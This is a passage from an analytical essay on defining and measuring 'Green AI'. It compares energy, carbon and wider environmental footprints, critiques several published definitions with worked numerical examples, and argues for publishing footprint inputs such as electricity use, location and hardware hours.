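The method multiplies an operation count by constants to get grams of CO2, so it can't show whether one company uses cleaner electricity than another. It is useful for a rough estimate of the total, which is all that McGinness and colleagues claim for it.

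Carbon becomes less informative as grids get cleaner. *How Green Can AI Be?* (2024) puts the lower limit for carbon intensity at about 15 to 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, based on today's cleanest grids. At 20 grams, the 1,200 kWh job in the running example would emit 24 kg. An inefficient program using twice the electricity would add only another 24 kg, but would also double the demand for water and keep the chips busy for longer. In the study's simulation, the footprints of new models still rose when carbon intensity was cut by 25% every year.

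### The case for the broadest level

Only the broadest level can show that a change has moved harm from carbon to water, land or minerals, as happens when the job moves to site B's hydropower. Efficiency gains can also shift harm. According to the 2025 version of *Efficiency Is Not Enough*, manufacturing accounts for roughly 10% of emissions in data centres but 40% to 80% for devices such as phones and sensors. If developers make a model efficient enough to run on a phone, the data centre uses less electricity. But if people buy new phones to run it, factories and mines do more harm, which neither the model's energy use nor its operating emissions would show.

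*Integrating Ecological, Carbon and Water footprint into a "Footprint Family" of indicators* (Galli et al., 2011) starts from the same premise, that no single indicator can capture human pressure on the planet.

Fernandez and colleagues also make the practical argument that governments already know how to use life cycle assessment. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 requires it for deciding which hydrogen producers qualify for federal incentives. However, the law covers only greenhouse gases, so this example supports counting the whole life cycle but not every kind of harm.

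The main objection is that the data are poor. Wright and colleagues, who want researchers to look beyond efficiency, admit that nobody knows how much of the damage from mining and electronic waste is due to machine learning. If researchers had to measure everything for a paper to count as Green AI, very few papers would qualify.

Their remedy is systems thinking, which means studying how the parts of a system affect each other. They apply it to mixed precision, a technique that stores some numbers in fewer bits. Mixed precision saves energy in each run, but researchers may do more experiments because runs are faster, and a faster model may attract more users, who need more hardware. Systems thinking is a good way to find effects that an energy measurement would miss. However, it doesn't measure how large they are, and two analysts could include different effects and reach opposite conclusions.

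Wright and colleagues still want researchers to keep improving efficiency. They count grams of CO2 per unit of output as a kind of efficiency, so their criticism applies to the carbon footprint of one answer as much as to its energy use. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) similarly argues that demand from reasoning models has no natural limit, so efficiency alone can't contain it.

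### Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz's argument

Verdecchia and colleagues conclude that the broadest level "seems best fitted to define the field of Green AI". They argue in a few sentences that reducing AI's impact to energy is overly simplistic, citing *Counting Carbon* by Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia. But that study measured carbon, so it supports going beyond energy but doesn't show a need to go beyond carbon.

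To support that further step, they say that green resources are "sustainable but not infinite", citing an earlier article that Verdecchia co-wrote. This is true, since even a wind farm takes up land and contains metal, but it isn't evidence about AI. Better evidence came later, such as Falk and colleagues' results on the minerals used to make the A100.

Verdecchia and colleagues define Green AI as using AI to reduce humans' impact on the environment, in terms of the natural resources they use, and/or reducing the impact of AI itself. They say the definition also allows studies of energy or carbon alone, and serves as a warning that such studies show only part of the impact.

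They chose the papers for their review using a narrower idea of Green AI than the definition they recommend. They excluded studies of special hardware partly because they considered hardware "only marginal to the definition of Green AI", citing Schwartz and colleagues. That is reasonable if Green AI means efficient computation, but hardware is central to their proposed definition because it contains the minerals.

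### Should the term include AI that helps the environment?

A reasonable argument for including it is that studying AI's benefits separately makes it easy to praise the savings and forget AI's own impact.

However, the "and/or" means that a project only has to meet half of the definition. A company could train an enormous model on coal power, use it to plan wind farms, and call the result Green AI without measuring how much electricity it used. The definition also covers practices "aimed at" reducing harm, so the project would qualify even if the plans didn't reduce any. It could also be both Green AI and Red AI, the two kinds of research that Schwartz and colleagues wanted to distinguish.

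The addition is also one-sided, because it includes uses of AI that help the environment but ignores those that harm it. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that the usual debate overlooks all the applications with negative effects, intended or not. An example would be a program that helps an oil company find new oil fields. If the benefits of using AI belong in the definition, so do these harms, and the term would then cover nearly all of AI's effects on the environment.

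The addition therefore makes the term less clear. Clemm and Wimalawarne's separate name, "green by AI", keeps the two subjects distinct. A study can still cover both if it follows Rojahn and Grum's rule of using the same boundary for benefits and harm.

### Rojahn and Grum's definition

Rojahn and Grum define Green AI, in a single sentence of more than 100 words, as the best possible version of an AI system, with the least harm to the environment and the greatest benefit over its whole life. The harms include greenhouse gas emissions and the use of energy, water and materials, both in manufacturing the hardware and in using the system.

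Taken literally, this definition is too strict. Under it, a developer who halves a model's water use hasn't produced Green AI if more could be saved, and nobody can prove that a system has reached the minimum. A system is also unlikely to achieve the least harm and the greatest benefit at once, so someone has to decide how much harm to accept for more benefit.

The list of "positive environmental impacts" is also odd. Its examples are better working conditions, faster work, better products and lower production costs. None of these is an environmental benefit in itself, and lower costs can lead to more production. Yet Rojahn and Grum want to keep Green AI separate from "Sustainable AI", their wider term for work that also covers fairness, access to services and workers' rights.

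The useful part is the set of conditions for calling one system greener than another. An analyst must declare the boundary, base the result on measurements or calibrated estimates, state the uncertainty, and publish targets and rules for trade-offs. The analyst can compare the system with an earlier version, the best existing alternative, or a way of doing the task without AI. Comparing it with a non-AI method would show whether a spreadsheet does the job as well as a language model, which a ranking of language models would miss.

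They also propose a "Green AI balance", which would combine energy, carbon, water and materials to place systems on a scale from less to more green. The balance needs explicit weights, but they don't suggest any, and they describe it as a candidate that still has to be validated.

### Frimpong's three strands

Frimpong (2025), in *What Counts as Green AI?*, a preprint, doesn't choose a definition. It divides the literature by what researchers are trying to achieve:

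| Strand | What Green AI means | Main blind spot, according to Frimpong |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reducing the computation and carbon needed to build and run models | Mining, electronic waste and growth in total use |
| Sustainability | Using AI to solve environmental problems | The environmental cost of the AI itself |
| Critical-ecological | Questioning whether "green" hides exploitation and inequality | Lack of technical detail and measurements |

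The strands don't match the three levels of measurement. Operation counts and carbon footprints both belong to the efficiency strand. The sustainability strand is the use of AI that Verdecchia and colleagues added to their definition. The critical-ecological strand overlaps with the broadest level because both cover mining, water and waste, but the strand also covers who is harmed. Frimpong mentions people in Ghana who process discarded electronics and are exposed to heavy metals. A life cycle assessment might include the same metals in a worldwide toxicity total, which wouldn't show that these people were harmed.

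The figures in Frimpong's preprint need checking. Frimpong says that training one model can emit over 500 tons of CO2, comparable to five cars. This seems to mix up GPT-3's emissions with the older "five cars" estimate for architecture search. Frimpong also says that an average very large data centre uses 3 to 5 million gallons of cooling water a day. At that rate, about a hundred of them would consume the 560 billion litres a year that the IEA estimates for all the world's data centres, so the figure probably describes sites with unusually high water use.

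Frimpong calls Green AI a "contested boundary project", meaning that researchers still disagree about what belongs to the field. The description is accurate and explains why papers on Green AI can seem to contradict each other when they are about different subjects, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two systems does less harm.

### Are they "levels of abstraction"?

Verdecchia and colleagues call energy efficiency, carbon footprint and ecological footprint "levels of abstraction" but don't explain the phrase. In computing, a higher level of abstraction usually hides detail, so a programmer can write an instruction to save a file without knowing how the disk works. But to go from energy to carbon to ecological footprint, the analyst has to add details about the grid, the water supply and the factories.

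The phrase also suggests that each level contains the one below. That is partly true of energy and carbon, since analysts need the energy use to calculate emissions. But energy efficiency is a ratio, and nobody can work out a total footprint from it without knowing how much people use the system. Whether a study looks at one answer or a whole service is a separate choice from which impact it measures, as the chatbot example shows. Its developers halved the energy per answer and moved it from site A's grid to site B's, while the number of answers tripled:

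| | One answer, before | One answer, after | One day, before | One day, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 Wh | 0.5 Wh | 1,000 kWh | 1,500 kWh |
| CO2e from electricity | 0.4 g | 0.025 g | 400 kg | 75 kg |
| Water for electricity | 1.5 ml | 3 ml | 1,500 litres | 9,000 litres |

All twelve numbers are correct. Electricity use falls per answer but rises per day, while carbon emissions fall and water use rises on both measures. The three levels cover only some of these combinations, because they measure energy as a ratio and carbon as a total.

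Carbon and the broadest level overlap in another way, because greenhouse gases are one of the impacts in a full environmental footprint. That footprint is therefore a collection of measurements that must be weighted to produce one number. Adding even a few measures can make a ranking depend on someone's choices. *AI-CARE* (2026) tested image models on accuracy, energy and carbon together and found that the rankings were sensitive to the criteria used.

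Another problem is that the review recorded each paper's level of measurement under the heading "Green AI Definition". Verdecchia and colleagues conclude from the results that most studies consider Green AI "exclusively related to energy efficiency". But the counts show what researchers measured, not how they define the field.

"Scope" would be a clearer word than "level of abstraction" for the range of impacts a study covers. Researchers could then state separately whether their figure is for one answer, one training run or a whole service.

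### Publishing the inputs instead

Researchers, like companies, could publish the inputs to a footprint instead of arguing over which result to report. *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* recommends reporting emissions only alongside the running time, hardware, power estimates, location and conversion method. At a minimum, researchers could report electricity consumption, which Debus, Piraud and colleagues (2023) call for in the title of their article, *Reporting electricity consumption is essential for sustainable AI*.

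Readers can recalculate or correct a carbon estimate only if they know the energy use and location behind it. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) estimates that a 90-day training run in Iowa would use 49 million kWh. At the regional average of 428 grams per kilowatt-hour, the run would emit 20,970 tonnes of CO2e. The US Environmental Protection Agency also has a figure of 806 grams for power stations that don't run constantly, which is closer to a marginal intensity and would raise the total to about 39,500 tonnes. The paper puts the difference at 15,300 tonnes, but its own inputs give about 18,500.

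When developers don't report the location, other researchers have to make assumptions about the electricity used. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses the world average of 445 grams if a model's documentation doesn't say where training took place. For a model trained on a grid that emits 50 grams, the estimate would be about nine times the actual figure. The paper also uses the same PUE for every data centre. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) calculates emissions for several electricity mixes instead of assuming a location for the data centres.

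These are the main inputs and what readers can do with them:

| What the developer publishes | What others can calculate | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Server energy, PUE and output | Total electricity and energy per answer | Whether the answers are equally good |
| Region and dates | Carbon, and water used by power stations | Which power stations met the extra demand |
| Water used on site | Total water, weighted for scarcity | How scarce water is near the power stations |
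| Type of hardware and hours of use | Share of manufacturing emissions and metals | Lifetime of the hardware and conditions at the factory |
| Boundary | Whether two figures cover the same things | How to fill in anything left out |

For the job in the running example, the hardware entry would be one server with eight GPUs for 200 hours, or 1,600 GPU-hours. If a GPU runs continuously for three years, as Falk and colleagues assumed, the job uses up 6% of one GPU's life. If GPUs turn out to last six years, anyone can revise the figure to 3% without asking the developer for new data.

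None of the existing proposals includes the whole list. Chiu's includes energy, carbon, carbon intensity, PUE and region, which is enough to recalculate the emissions from electricity but not the impact of the hardware or the water used for cooling. *Position: Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) calls for the training emissions, water use and lineage of major open models to be published by 2027. Lineage, meaning the earlier models a model builds on, could help analysts avoid counting the same training twice. But without the energy use and location, nobody could recalculate the emissions and water figures using another method.

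Many researchers already publish part of the information. Chiu found that 57.3% of 1,000 papers from a leading 2025 conference gave details of their computing and 5.9% gave a carbon figure. (The poster's headline gives 1.8% for carbon, but the poster later gives that number as the share that reported computing, energy and carbon together.) McGinness and colleagues used a language model to check all 5,285 main papers from another 2025 conference. About 40% gave some measure of computing cost and only about 1% mentioned environmental impact. Adding energy and location would take little extra work for researchers who run their own machines, but those who use a commercial model usually can't find out either one.

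Companies would also have to report how many answers a model gives, so that others could divide the impact of training among those answers. But the inputs can't replace data that chip makers keep private, and they would not show whether cheaper answers led people to use more of them or who lives near the mines.

Publishing inputs also leaves someone else to decide which system is greener. A buyer choosing between site A and site B still needs a way to compare 414 kg of CO2e with 6,140 litres of water. The buyer could set limits instead of weights, for example by ruling out any site in a region with serious water shortages and then choosing the remaining site with the lowest emissions. Setting the limit is also a value judgement, but it is easier to explain to local residents than an exchange rate between litres and kilograms.
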